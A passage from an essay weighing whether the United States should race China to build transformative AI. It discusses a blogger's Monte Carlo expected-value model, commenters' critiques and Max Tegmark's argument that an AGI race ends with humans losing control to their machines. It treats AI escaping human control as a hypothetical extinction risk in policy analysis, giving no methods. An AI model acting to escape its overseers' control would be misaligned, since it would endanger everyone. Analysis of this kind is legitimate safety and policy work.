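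In 2024 a blogger modeled the same choice in more detail with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and averages the results. In the model, extinction is worth 0, and a future in which an international consortium safely develops transformative AI is worth 1 on average. A future led by the United States after a race is worth 0.95, and one led by China is worth 0.8. The chance that AI ends in catastrophe is 10% if the United States wins a race and 20% if China does. If the United States doesn't race, China always develops transformative AI first, but takes more care. The chance of catastrophe is then 15%, and a safe outcome is worth 0.85.

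To his surprise, racing had a slightly higher average value, 0.754 against 0.722. He then considered an American campaign for the consortium, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to 2%. The campaign was worse than racing at a 10% chance of success and better at 20%. He reported 20% as the threshold, but his averages imply a break-even point of about 12%.

His result depends heavily on the probabilities of catastrophe, which he chose to suit a typical reader. He later put his own estimates at about 60%, mostly from races, and about 45% without a race. With those estimates, the same calculation gives racing a value of about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47, so he should apparently reject his model's headline conclusion.

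Commenters also found problems with the structure, since a slower America might still finish first and China might slow down in response. One argued that campaigning for an international project doesn't require anyone to stop racing, because America could keep working until China agreed. If so, the campaign is worthwhile if it has some chance of success, takes few resources and doesn't delay safety work.

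The simulation tells us little about the invented regime, because its average Chinese-led future keeps most of the value of the best option, while the regime keeps only a tenth of the free future's value. In his model, only about 8% of Chinese victories in a race would be worth a tenth of the consortium's future or less. Someone who expected Chinese control to be that bad half the time would find a much stronger case for racing, even if they accepted all his extinction probabilities. His model and the invented example therefore reach different answers partly because they assume different risks, and partly because they assume different futures after a Chinese victory.

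### A race nobody can win

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, rejects the idea that racing protects anyone from a rival. In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), he attacks Amodei's proposal that democracies should scale up AI quickly and use their lead to win over or isolate their adversaries. Tegmark calls the competition to build AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

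Tegmark's argument depends on AGI being built before anyone knows how to control it, which he thinks will probably happen. Whichever country won the race would then lose power to its own machines. He also thinks an American race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both countries would cut corners. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", with democracy ascendant, but Tegmark expects an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

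If he is right about control, it hardly matters who wins. Suppose a country that wins a race has a 90% chance of losing control of its AI, which would mean extinction. Even if one's own side were certain to win and stay free, the race would be worth only 0.1 × 60, or 6. Now suppose a slower path has a 50% chance of losing control, with even odds between the regime and a free future if control holds. That path would be worth 0.5 × 33, or 16.5, which is much better despite a 25% chance of the regime.

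Tegmark instead proposes developing "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific tasks, and holding back AGI until its makers can give quantitative guarantees of safety. He compares this requirement to the rule that jet engines must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects America and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then press the rest of the world to follow.

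This is the weakest part of his case. A government will hold back for its own sake only if it shares his view of the danger, and leaders who thought they had a 95% chance of keeping control might well go ahead. Tool AI also doesn't remove the danger of dictatorship. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders can control it, and a rival would need controllable AI to watch its subjects and fight its enemies. Tools weaker than AGI might not let a rival conquer the world, but they could make one country's dictatorship very hard to remove.

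A commenter on the essay says the main disagreement is whether permanent authoritarianism is more likely than a loss of control. He guesses that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervened, and the chance of doom at 5–25%. If the chance of the regime were 60% and racing would halve it, racing would be worth up to 27 percentage points of extra extinction risk on the invented scale. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree completely about whether to race because they estimate these probabilities differently.

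Neither could settle the matter by saying that the outcome they fear is existential and therefore worth preventing whatever the consequences, because racing to prevent it also raises the chance of extinction. Cutting the regime's chance from 10% to 9% gains 0.54 points of expected value, but raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point loses 0.6.
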